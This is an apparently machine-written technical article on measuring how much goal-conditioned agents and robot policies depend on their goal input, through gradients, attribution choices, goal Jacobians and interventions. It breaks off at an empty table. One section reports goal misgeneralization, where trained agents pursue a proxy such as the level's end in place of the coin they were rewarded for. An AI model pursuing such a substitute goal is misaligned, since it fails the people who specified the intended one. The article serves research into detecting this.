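# Measuring how much an agent's actions depend on its goal input, using gradients and attention

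## Goal inputs and what it means for an action to depend on them

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system whose input includes a statement of what it should achieve. The same trained network can therefore serve many goals. For example, a robot arm can put a bowl in the drawer or on the stove, depending on the instruction. Engineers train the agent on examples that pair goals with behaviour, hoping the network learns to let the goal determine the behaviour. It may not learn this, because its input also includes a view of the scene, and in training the scene alone is often enough to work out what to do.

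Researchers have used several tools to measure how much an action depends on the goal input. A gradient is the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input numbers, so it measures how fast the output changes when one of those numbers changes slightly. Integrated gradients averages such derivatives along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Attention weights come from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models and most large robot models. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of positions, or tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions in which each position draws information from other positions in each layer. The network computes these weights afresh for each input. All of these tools can yield an attribution, a score that credits part of the output to one part of the input.

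The policy is the function that turns inputs into actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) writes it as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ given the state $s$ and the goal $g$. A robot with a camera never sees the full state of the world, so here $s$ stands for whatever observation the policy receives. The goal channel is the part of the input that carries $g$.

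### Forms of goal channel

The simplest kind of goal is a target state. In *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, the goal is another state of the same environment, and the episode ends when the agent reaches it. Training data for this setting is easy to get because any recorded trajectory can be used, with a state the agent reached later on labeled as the goal after the fact. Researchers call this hindsight relabeling.

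Most OGBench tasks also have a version with pixel observations, in which the goal is an image. Robot learning uses goal images too. *Multimodal Diffusion Transformer* (2024) took them from the final state of each recorded run. A goal image usually shows the same table and arm as the current camera image, so only a small part of it contains information about the goal.

An instruction in words is the most familiar form. The policy cuts the text into tokens and maps each one to a vector.

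The fourth form is a single number, the desired return. *Decision Transformer* (2021) treats control as sequence prediction and places a token for the total remaining reward, $\hat{R}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{H} r_i$, before each state and action. In training, this number comes from the recording. In use, a person picks the starting value and the program subtracts each reward after it is received, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of policies indexed by the requested return. *Decision Transformer* found requested and achieved returns highly correlated on every task, but *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) holds that the model cannot align the two. Both can be right, because an agent can earn more when asked for more yet always miss the requested figure.

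### The robot models and the LIBERO tasks

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA starts from a network already trained on images and text, which engineers then train further on recordings of robots at work. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

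Here $o_t$ is the observation (camera images and the robot's joint positions), $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is a chunk of consecutive actions. Training makes the demonstrated actions more probable. The objective doesn't directly reward using $\ell$, so if $o_t$ already predicts the actions, the model can meet the objective without using $\ell$.

*OpenVLA* (2024) presents one of three VLAs that recur in this literature, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model takes one image and an instruction and outputs a seven-dimensional movement. It divides each dimension into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each the way a language model predicts a word.

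Physical Intelligence's π0.5 generates continuous movements by flow matching, as did its predecessor in *π0* (2024). A separate set of weights, the action expert, starts from random numbers and, at each of several steps, outputs a direction in which to move them. The final numbers are a chunk of actions. Black and colleagues describe π0.5 as first generating a subtask in words ("pick up the plate") and then acting on it, so the action distribution depends on the overall instruction only through the subtask text. Anyone measuring goal dependence in π0.5 therefore has to decide whether the instruction or the subtask counts as the goal input.

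NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, a 3-billion-parameter model for humanoid robots, in April 2026. A vision-language module processes the images and the instruction. A 32-layer diffusion transformer then turns the module's output and the robot's joint state into motor commands, similarly removing noise step by step.

The usual test bed is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). It is divided into suites of ten tasks, and each suite varies something different. In the Spatial suite, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the correct bowl can be identified only by its location. In Object, the robot puts a particular grocery item in a basket. Tasks in Long require several steps. Goal keeps the scene fixed and changes the task. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) lists a cabinet, a stove, a wine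 rack, a bowl, a plate, a wine bottle and a box of cream cheese in this scene, with tasks such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove.

### Success without the goal

A high success rate does not necessarily mean that a policy uses its instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA with the instructions masked out, so that it could learn what to do only from visual input. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated household benchmark, this model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same architecture trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

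The two models differed more on individual tasks than on average. The model without instructions did better at putting a bottle in a cabinet (70% against 46%) and much worse at moving an object from a plate to a bowl (26% against 60%). But a reader could not tell from the averages alone which model had ever received an instruction.

On LIBERO, Lian and colleagues ran the same comparison and found where it breaks down.

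| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites each scene belongs to one task, so recognising the scene settles what to do. In the Goal suite ten tasks share a scene, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by settling on one of the ten regardless of the request. Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory, writing $v$ for what the camera sees:

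$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

Once the scene is known, the information shared by the instruction and the action cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. People collect robot data by repeating one task in one scene, which pushes both quantities towards zero. A network trained on such data therefore gains almost nothing by learning to use the instruction.

In their pilot, Lian and colleagues trained a second model without language, rather than looking inside the ordinary model to check whether it used the instruction. The pilot therefore shows that a model can succeed on most of these tasks without the instruction, but the ordinary model might still use all of it.

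A policy that needs the goal input may still use little of its content. *LIBERO* compared real instructions with bare labels such as "Task 5", fed through the same text encoder, and found no statistically significant difference in how well the agent learned the Long tasks. The agent may have used the encoded sentence only to identify the task, without using its meaning. Zhou and colleagues make the general point, for target states as well as language, that supplying a goal input does not produce a policy that follows it, and that dependence on the goal can emerge only when the goal adds information about the right action.

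### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization, the AI safety concern behind these measurements, occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This happened even though the agent had been rewarded only for getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another agent, which was supposed to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It learned to follow its expert partner and kept following when the partner went the wrong way.

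The direct way to find such a fault is to build situations in which the intended goal and the substitute would lead to different actions. This takes work, and it requires guessing what the substitute might be. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran each of their maze agents for 100 episodes in each of 276 test environments to map what it had come to prefer. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) avoids the guessing by training policies as decision trees that a person can read, and notes that other policies need external methods or complex test cases.

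Situations that would show which goal a policy pursues are sometimes unavailable before deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a situation non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. If all the situations available before deployment are non-distinguishing, good performance in them cannot rule out the substitute. This is why it is appealing to look inside the policy and measure, on familiar inputs, how much its actions depend on the goal input.

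The analogy with goal inputs is imperfect because the coin was part of the picture, and the agent had no separate input specifying its goal. A separate goal input makes dependence on the goal easier to test, because one knows which input to examine and can change it without changing the scene. But if a scene always came with the same instruction in training, pairing that scene with a new instruction produces an unfamiliar input.

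### Sensitivity, attribution and goal following

"Does the policy depend on its goal?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Sensitivity:** does the action change when the goal changes and the observation stays the same?
- **Attribution:** how much of this particular action does a given method credit to the goal? The goal share is the attribution given to the goal channel divided by the attribution given to all inputs.
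- **Goal following:** when the goal changes, does behaviour change to suit it?

Researchers can measure sensitivity and attribution at a single recorded moment, which roboticists call open loop. Measuring goal following generally requires closed loop, where the policy acts, observes the result and acts again, because researchers need to see where it ends up.

A toy case shows how far apart these can be. A gripper sits at 0 on a line, with a can at $-1$ and a milk carton at $+1$. The goal input is $g = 0$ for "fetch the can" and $g = 1$ for "fetch the milk". Suppose the policy sets the gripper's velocity to

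$$a = 0.5\,x_{\text{can}} - 0.1\,g$$

where $x_{\text{can}}$ is the can's position. Asked for the can, the gripper moves at $-0.5$. Asked for the milk, it moves at $-0.6$. So the action is sensitive to the goal, and the gripper goes to the can both times, slightly faster when the request was for milk. Measured from a reference point where both inputs are zero, the goal accounts for 0.1 of the 0.6, a goal share of one sixth.

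The same failure can occur when the goal share is high. If the coefficients are swapped, so that $a = 0.1\,x_{\text{can}} - 0.5\,g$, a request for milk again gives $-0.6$ and the gripper still heads for the can, even though the goal share is now five sixths. A large attribution means that the goal input moved the action a long way, but the movement may have been in the wrong direction.

A policy can also follow its goal perfectly and still show zero sensitivity to it at a moment when both goals require the same next step. If the can and the milk were both to the left, for example, the policy might start with the same movement for either request.

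Real robot policies behave much like the gripper. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that policies succeed less often when given random sentences as instructions, so the policies are sensitive to language. But when told to fetch a different object in the same scene, they rarely pick it up.

### Faithfulness, and intervention as the yardstick

An attribution method returns numbers whether or not they describe the policy correctly. Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches what determines the model's output. If a method attributes most of an action to the instruction, but replacing the instruction doesn't change the action, the attribution is suspect.

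That check is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or a value inside the network to see what the policy then does. The change can be as simple as a new instruction, or it can be internal, such as blocking the action tokens from reading the instruction tokens or copying a value from one run into another. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that the field often treats such causal tests as the gold standard, but they argue for a different standard.

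Their experiment shows that attention patterns can be useful for predicting a model's behaviour without being faithful to what causes it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules equally well: either the numbers of opening and closing marks are equal, or the marks also nest properly. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings, but they differed on strings where the two rules give different answers. In some models, attention weights on familiar strings tracked the nesting, and those models usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. Yet when Li and colleagues disabled the attention heads responsible (a head is one of several parallel sets of attention weights in a layer), they found that some kinds of head suppressed the nesting rule.

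An attribution can fail to explain a model's mechanism and still help predict what the model will do in other settings. Li and colleagues could show this because they had hundreds of models and could test each one on the unfamiliar strings. Someone with a single robot policy has no such population to calibrate against, and changing the goal and watching the robot is still their most direct check.

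## Choosing what to measure and how to add it up

A policy's measured goal share depends on which output researchers explain, how they combine thousands of small scores, and when in the episode they measure it. Two researchers can therefore get very different figures for the same policy without either making a mistake. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the researcher specifies choices like these.

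### The output to explain

Gradient methods explain one number at a time, but a policy usually outputs many. OpenVLA computes a raw score, or logit, for every bin of every movement dimension, and π0.5 outputs a chunk of actions. The researcher has to reduce these outputs to a single number before computing gradients.

Take a policy that chooses among separate actions and gives action $b$ the logit $z_b$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_a = e^{z_a} / \sum_b e^{z_b}$. For any input number $x$,

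$$\frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x} - \sum_b p_b \frac{\partial z_b}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial p_a}{\partial x} = p_a \, \frac{\partial \log p_a}{\partial x}$$

The logit of the chosen action can change even when the action probabilities don't. If a brighter image raises every logit by 2, the image gets credit for raising the chosen action's logit, although all the probabilities stay the same. Probability and log-probability are unaffected by such a shift, but their gradients shrink when the policy is confident. With two actions, the derivative of the probability with respect to the difference in logits is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A confident policy therefore has tiny gradients even for the inputs that determined its choice.

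The margin $z_a - z_b$ between the chosen action and the runner-up avoids both problems. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this kind of logit difference most for measuring the effects of interventions. For goal dependence, the most useful comparison is often with the action that a different goal would call for, even if that action is not the runner-up.

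These choices change the results. Nguyen ran integrated gradients on a language model answering 120 factual questions and varied only the score, using the logit, log-probability or probability of the generated token. The rank correlations between the resulting orderings of the prompt tokens were between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. Plain gradients of the probability and log-probability would have given identical orderings, because those gradients differ only by the factor $p_a$, but $p_a$ changes along the path that integrated gradients follows.

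The choice of metric also affects the results of interventions such as activation patching. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), the same patching experiment on GPT-2 XL gave one word position in the prompt a relative weight of 4.33 when scored by probability and 1.22 when scored by logit difference.

### Why a value estimate can mislead

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward to come. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows that explaining this estimate instead of the action can overstate or understate an input's effect on the action, even though the estimate is convenient to use because it is already a single number. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input becomes known, taken over every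 order in which the inputs could become known.

The first example is a small grid in which the best move is always north. The expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones, so someone who doesn't know the agent's position would predict 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5, even though the agent goes north whatever the coordinate is. In the second example, a noughts-and-crosses player has to block its opponent. Perfect play always ends in a draw, so the predicted return never changes and every square gets zero credit, including the two that make the block necessary.

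A goal input would raise the same problem. Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor and its goal is either 5 or 10 metres away along it. The value estimate will depend heavily on the goal, but the robot drives forward either way.

Measuring the expected reward of the chosen action is not much safer. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes a chess position in which the program Stockfish traps two pieces with its bishop. Removing White's queen lowers the value of every move, so earlier methods marked the queen as important, although it plays no part in the trap. Puri and colleagues instead scored each piece by how much removing it changed the chosen move's advantage over the others, and gave less weight to pieces whose removal mainly changed how the other moves compared with each other. In a test with forty chess players, the players solved 57% of puzzles without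 a map of the important pieces, 72% with the new maps, and only 41% and 25% with maps from two earlier methods. The experiment doesn't establish which map best matched Stockfish's own computation.

Explaining an agent's action does not necessarily explain the outcome. Beechey and colleagues imagine a driver at a junction where both turnings are equally good, who turns left only on seeing a road sign. The sign deserves full credit for the turn but none for the driver's arrival time. A later paper, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), separates behaviour, outcomes and predictions as things to explain, and finds that earlier work often mixed them up. A goal share is about behaviour, so it is a limited measure of goal following, which is mostly about outcomes.

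### Reducing a vector of movements to a number

For continuous actions, researchers usually start with the mean action. π0.5 generates actions from random starting numbers, so the researcher has to fix those numbers or average over several draws. The mean is a vector, and one could report a separate result for each dimension, but several recent methods reduce it to a scalar.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, wanted to know how much π0.5 relied on the pixels of the object it was supposed to handle. They averaged the actions in a chunk to get a vector $u$, then projected it onto its own direction:

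$$s = u^\top \, \mathrm{sg}\!\left(\frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert_2 + \epsilon}\right)$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the direction as a constant during differentiation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. They summed the size of the gradient of $s$ over the object's pixels and divided it by the same sum over the whole image. Using the goal channel in place of the object's pixels, and all inputs in place of the image, would give a goal share.

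The projection gives one number per action and needs no second goal, but it measures only changes along the direction in which the robot is already moving. If $u = (1, 0)$ and a small change in the goal turns it into $(1, 0.1)$, then $s$ remains 1. The projection therefore assigns no influence to an input that steers the arm without changing its speed, even though steering is much of a goal's purpose.

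*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) uses the sum of the squared action outputs over all denoising steps. At each step, the gradient of the squared length points along the existing output, so this score, too, misses changes in the output's direction that leave its length the same. It also adds together dimensions with different units, such as translation and rotation, and gives larger outputs more weight.

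One remedy is to project onto a direction that matters for the task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, do this for robots that receive a new instruction partway through a task. They write $\Delta$ for the resulting change in the policy's mean action, and $d^\star$ for the change that the new task requires, which they estimate from successful runs. Their transmission ratio is

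$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta, d^\star \rangle}{\lVert d^\star \rVert^2}$$

A $\rho$ of 1 means the action changed by the full required amount in the required direction. $\rho$ would be negative in the earlier example, where the gripper moved faster towards the can when asked for milk. Computing $\rho$ requires a second instruction, so it measures the effect of an intervention. The same direction $d^\star$ could also define the scalar that a gradient method differentiates.

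When a policy outputs its actions as tokens, another candidate is the log-probability of the whole generated sequence. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) used the average of this log-probability over tokens in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*.

### Signs, sums and means

Once every input number has a score, the researcher has to decide which inputs to include in the total. A policy that generates its action token by token reads its own earlier tokens as input. In Nguyen's experiments, such tokens received 29% of the attribution, compared with 25% for the question the model was answering. Counting these tokens as "not the goal" will understate the goal's role if the goal helped shape them.

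The total depends on whether the scores keep their signs. If one instruction token pushes the gripper left by 0.3 and another pushes it right by 0.3, their signed sum is 0 and their absolute sum is 0.6. Signed scores can also produce shares outside the range 0–100%. If the goal contributes +0.6 and the scene contributes −0.5, the total is 0.1 and the goal's share is 600%.

Taking absolute values keeps the share between 0 and 1, but it lets noise accumulate. Random scores of ±0.001 on 500 image tokens have an absolute sum of 0.5, while their signed sum would typically be about 0.02 in size. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) describes a compromise that sums the signed scores over the numbers representing each token, takes the absolute value of each token's total, and then adds up those values across tokens. Opposing effects can then cancel within a token but not between tokens.

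The choice between sums and means can reverse the impression a result gives. Suppose a policy receives 500 image tokens with an attribution of 0.0016 each and 20 instruction tokens with 0.01 each. The totals are

$$500 \times 0.0016 = 0.8, \qquad 20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$$

so the goal share is 20%. But an average instruction token counts for $0.01 / 0.0016 = 6.25$ times as much as an average image token. One could report that the image dominates or that language does. The token counts are realistic: *Focusing on What Matters* (2025) gives 256 tokens for a single image, about ten times as many as for an instruction, and many robots have two cameras.

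The sum better measures how much of the action came through the goal channel, while the mean better measures how much a typical goal token matters. Both depend on how engineers divide up the input. If they split every image token into two with half the attribution each, the goal's share stays at 20% but the ratio per token doubles to 12.5. If they add a second camera whose 500 tokens also score 0.0016 each, the ratio stays the same but the share falls to 11%. Polite filler in the instruction would lower the mean without changing the sum. Reporting both measures with the token counts lets readers convert between them.

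Some methods rescale each channel separately, which can make a goal share impossible to recover. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds that comparing raw attributions across images and text is biased, so it measures each token against the average for its own modality. This helps rank words and image patches together, but it removes the difference in overall level between the two modalities, which a goal share is meant to capture. Agrawal and colleagues normalise the image scores and the instruction scores separately, so each set adds up to 1 even if the policy ignores the instruction.

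### Units

When the goal is a position, the gradient of the action with respect to the goal depends on the goal's unit. Suppose a policy sets the gripper's velocity to $a = 0.5\,g$, with $g$ in metres, so the derivative is 0.5. If an engineer supplies the same goal in millimetres, the policy must compute $a = 0.0005\,g$ to behave identically, and the derivative is 1,000 times smaller. Comparing raw gradients would then suggest that the policy had almost stopped using its goal.

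Multiplying by the standard deviation of the coordinate repairs this. If goals in the data vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, or 200 millimetres, then

$$0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.0005 \times 200 = 0.1$$

The result is now in units of the action, and it estimates how much the action changes when the goal moves by a typical amount. But it depends on the recorded goals. If they are all at the same height, the height coordinate scores zero, even if the policy would react strongly to a new height.

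Multiplying the gradient by the coordinate itself also cancels the units, and Agrawal and colleagues do this for the robot's joint state. But the score then depends on where the origin is. A goal at the origin scores zero, and moving the origin to the other side of the table would change that score without changing the robot's behaviour.

### Which states and which moments

A policy that uses its instruction mainly to choose a target may have a high goal share for a few moments and a low one for the rest of the episode. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for such moments in *When Does Language Matter?* by translating the LIBERO instructions into nine other languages. They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different recipe. Average success fell from about 97% in English to between 51% and 65%, depending on the language and model. In the Goal suite it fell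 to between 6% and 17%, close to the 9.8% that Lian and colleagues measured for a model without instructions.

To find the steps at which language mattered, Dong and colleagues ran the policies in English and computed the gradient of the action $a_t$ with respect to each token. They averaged the gradient's size over the language tokens and over the visual tokens, and took the ratio:

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}} + \epsilon}$$

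This comparison is per token, like the 6.25 above. The ratio varied widely from step to step, and it tended to be high at the steps where translating the instruction changed the policy's internal state most.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether these steps mattered for success. While the robot worked from a translated instruction, they shifted its internal state towards states recorded under English instructions. They did this at the half of the steps with the highest ratios, at a random half, or at every step. Averaged over the nine languages, their results are:

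| Model | No correction | Random half | High-ratio half | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 57.8% | 62.5% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| π0.5 | 57.5% | 65.4% | 81.1% | 80.5% |

Correcting the half of the steps with the highest gradient ratios helped as much as correcting every step, and clearly more than correcting a random half. This is good evidence that high gradient ratios marked steps where language matters. Comparing with the low-ratio half would have been a sharper test, since a random half includes many high-ratio steps.

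A second test is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT in Chinese on the high-ratio half of the steps gave 85.5% success, nearly the 86.8% from using all of them, while a random half gave only 44.9%. But the model trained on the random half scored 0% on the Long suite, down from 65% before any fine-tuning, so that training run evidently damaged something besides the handling of language.

A translated instruction also states the same goal in an unfamiliar form, so these results concern sensitivity to wording more directly than dependence on the goal. But the failures suggest the two are linked. Of 100 failed runs that Dong and colleagues examined, 53 first went wrong while the robot was moving to its target and 18 during the grasp.

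Li, Liu and colleagues changed the goal itself and found an even sharper dependence on timing. They used two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite that differ only in which bowl to fetch. When they switched the instruction at the start, π0 and π0.5 followed the new one in 80 of 80 trials. When they switched it 15 steps later, the policies followed it in only 2 of 80, even though the gripper was still 20 to 40 steps from closing on the first bowl. For π0.5, the transmission ratio fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.42 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 20, then recovered to 0.45 at step 60. Attention to the instruction stayed near its initial level throughout.

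The timing also depends on which part of the goal changes. In the Goal suite, when the instruction switched to a different object at step 20, π0.5 followed the switch in only 12 of 48 trials. When only the object's destination changed, π0.5 followed the switch every time up to step 40. A researcher measuring at step 20 could therefore find that the policy depends strongly on the instruction or hardly at all, depending on which words they vary.

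Averaging the goal's share of attribution over an episode hides how it changes from step to step, and different ways of averaging can give very different results. Suppose the goal receives 1 unit of attribution out of 2 at one step and 1 out of 100 at the next. The mean of the two shares is 25.5%, but pooling the attributions first gives 2 out of 102, or about 2%. Plotting the share against time avoids having to choose a method.

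### What to report with a goal share

Nguyen asks for five things with any attribution: the score, what stays fixed, the output, the generation process and the inputs eligible for credit. For a goal share, a reader needs to know:

- which output the researcher explained, and how any vector became a single number;
- what stayed fixed, including random noise, earlier action tokens and any generated subtask;
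- which inputs count as the goal channel, which others are in the total, and how many tokens each has;
- the attribution method, with its reference input if it uses one;
- whether the scores are signed or absolute, summed or averaged, and how they were scaled;
- which states and time steps the figure covers, and how the researcher combined them.

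## Gradients of the action with respect to the goal

When the goal is a list of numbers, such as a target position for each cube on a table, a researcher can differentiate the action with respect to those numbers. This requires only the trained network and some recorded inputs, so the robot doesn't need to be run again.

### The goal Jacobian

Let $\mu(s,g)$ be the policy's mean action. The goal Jacobian and the state Jacobian are the matrices of its partial derivatives:

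$$J_g = \frac{\partial \mu(s,g)}{\partial g}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial \mu(s,g)}{\partial s}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $J_g$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in the action changes as the $j$-th number in the goal changes, with everything else fixed. To compare the two matrices, Zhou and colleagues use the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute values of the entries:

$$\text{goal share} = \frac{\lVert J_g \rVert_1}{\lVert J_g \rVert_1 + \lVert J_s \rVert_1}$$

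The computation goes as follows:

1. Take a state from the recorded data, and use the state $k$ steps later as the goal.
2. Run the policy on this pair and pick one number in the mean action.
3. Backpropagate from that number to the inputs, which gives one row of $J_g$ and one row of $J_s$. Repeat for every number in the action.
4. Add up the absolute values in each matrix and form the share.
5. Average over many pairs with the same $k$, then repeat for other values of $k$.

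Zhou and colleagues used 1,024 pairs at each distance and averaged over three training runs. Their goals are states of the same environment, so $s$ and $g$ contain the same coordinates in the same units. The ratio is therefore not skewed by differences in the number of inputs or their units, as it could be if the goal were a sentence and the state an image.

A good policy can have a goal share well below 100%. Suppose a gripper's velocity is $\mu = 0.8\,(g - s)$, where $g$ is the goal and $s$ is the gripper's position. The gripper heads straight for the goal and stops there, but its goal share is 50% because its velocity is equally sensitive to $g$ and $s$. Under the policy $\mu = 0.8\,g$, the goal share is 100%, but the gripper generally keeps moving after it reaches the goal. The share is therefore most useful for comparing policies that have the same inputs and tasks.

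### The link to Fisher information

For one common kind of policy, the size of the goal Jacobian has an exact statistical meaning. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s,g)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. Then

$$\log \pi(a \mid s,g) = -\frac{\lVert a - \mu(s,g) \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{const}, \qquad \nabla_g \log \pi = \frac{J_g^\top (a - \mu)}{\sigma^2}$$

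The Fisher information about $g$ is the average of this gradient times its own transpose. Since the average of $(a-\mu)(a-\mu)^\top$ is $\sigma^2 I$,

$$F(g) = \frac{J_g^\top \,(\sigma^2 I)\, J_g}{\sigma^4} = \frac{J_g^\top J_g}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \operatorname{tr} F(g) = \frac{\lVert J_g \rVert_F^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\lVert J_g \rVert_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries. Zhou and colleagues give this relation for the state Jacobian, and the algebra is the same for the goal.

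The trace measures how easily someone who sees the state and action could distinguish the goal from others very close to it. If the velocity changes by 0.5 for each metre the goal moves, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the Fisher information is $0.25 / 0.01 = 25$. An unbiased estimate of the goal from one action then has a standard error of at least $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ metres. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the information drops to 0.25 and the standard error rises to at least 2 metres. The goal Jacobian is 0.5 in both cases because it measures only how much the action changes, while the Fisher information also accounts for how much the noise obscures that change.

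The formula holds only if the variance is fixed. If a policy's variance were larger for some goals, its actions would carry information about the goal that $J_g$ doesn't measure. The goal share adds up absolute values instead of squares, so it is not a share of Fisher information. With one goal entry of 3 and one state entry of 1, the goal share is 75%, but the goal accounts for 90% of the combined Fisher trace.

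### Training on distant goals

Zhou and colleagues used the goal Jacobian to study a side effect of hindsight relabeling. An engineer who relabels recorded data can choose how far ahead the goal lies. Including distant goals seems necessary because the policy will face them in use. If a policy trained this way fails to reach a distant goal, that may be because the task is hard or because the policy has learned to use its goal less.

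To separate the two, they gave each policy an oracle planner at test time. The task stayed the same, but the planner supplied a series of optimal subgoals, each a fixed number of steps away, so the policy only had to reach nearby goals, however distant its training goals had been. The main comparison averages results over four environments, three of which require a robot arm to rearrange two, three or four cubes.

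They varied the training goals by giving more weight to later states, by changing the maximum distance, and by replacing 25%, 50% or 75% of the goals with unrelated states from the dataset. Policies trained by behavioural cloning, which copies the recorded actions, became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as their training goals moved further away. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, by an amount that depended on the training objective.

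Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference in results to how informative the goals are. Distance alone doesn't explain it, because policies could still do well when their training included some distant goals, provided that many were close, while unrelated goals hurt every algorithm. In a task with three cubes, the agent can move them in up to six different orders and reach the same final arrangement. A goal that shows only this arrangement doesn't show which cube the recorded agent moved first, whereas a goal a few steps ahead usually does. Reinforcement learning also uses a learned estimate of which actions lead to the goal, but the differences between actions in that estimate shrink with distance too.

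The Jacobians followed the same pattern. As the training goals became more distant, the goal share fell for both behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning, and for both flow-matching and Gaussian policies. It fell at every distance between state and goal, including short ones, and it fell sharply for behavioural cloning. Mixing in unrelated goals also lowered the goal share.

Zhou and colleagues caution that the Jacobian measures goal dependence only locally and does not estimate the mutual information between action and goal, which depends on the whole range of goals in the data.

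### A repair that leaves the goal Jacobian alone

They then tried to restore the lost sensitivity. They started from SAW, an existing algorithm that trains two policies. A teacher learns only from nearby subgoals. A student learns to reach distant goals, partly by imitating the action the teacher would choose for a subgoal $w$ on the way. Zhou and colleagues added a term that also makes the student's state Jacobian match the teacher's:

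$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \left\lVert J_s^{\text{student}}(s, g) - J_s^{\text{teacher}}(s, w) \right\rVert_2^2 \,\right]$$

In practice, subgoals that bring the agent closer to its goal get more weight. The student learns both the teacher's action and how that action would change if the state were slightly different. The training term for this sensitivity leaves out the goal Jacobian, the derivative of the action with respect to the goal, because the student and teacher receive different goals.

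Success rose from 4% to 30% on cube-triple and from 40% to 57% on cube-double, averaged over eight training runs. It rose from 26% to 41% on a puzzle with discrete states and from 73% to 87% on the largest maze for a four-legged robot. With four cubes it rose only from 0% to 3%. The goal Jacobian also grew, although the added term does not include it. Zhou and colleagues measured its absolute norm here, which is more informative than its share because the share would also rise if the state Jacobian shrank.

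They also split the state Jacobian by object while the arm moved three cubes. Without the added term, the policy's sensitivity was spread over all three cubes, and the policy failed at the first stage. With the term, sensitivity was concentrated on whichever cube the arm had to move next, and the policy finished the task. Since a failing policy encounters different states from a succeeding one, they repeated the measurement for both policies on the same scripted run and found the same contrast.

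### Does goal sensitivity cause the success?

Matching the teacher's state Jacobian raised both success and goal sensitivity on these tasks, but the experiment doesn't show that the increase in goal sensitivity caused the increase in success. The teacher's derivatives contain detailed information about which object matters at each moment, and learning this could separately improve the policy's aim and its response to the goal.

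Zhou and colleagues also tried a cruder change, a uniform penalty on the size of the state Jacobian, and they regard its modest benefits as evidence of a causal link between sensitivity and performance. The penalty used either absolute values ($\ell_1$) or squares ($\ell_2$):

| Environment | SAW | $\ell_1$ penalty | $\ell_2$ penalty | Matching the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
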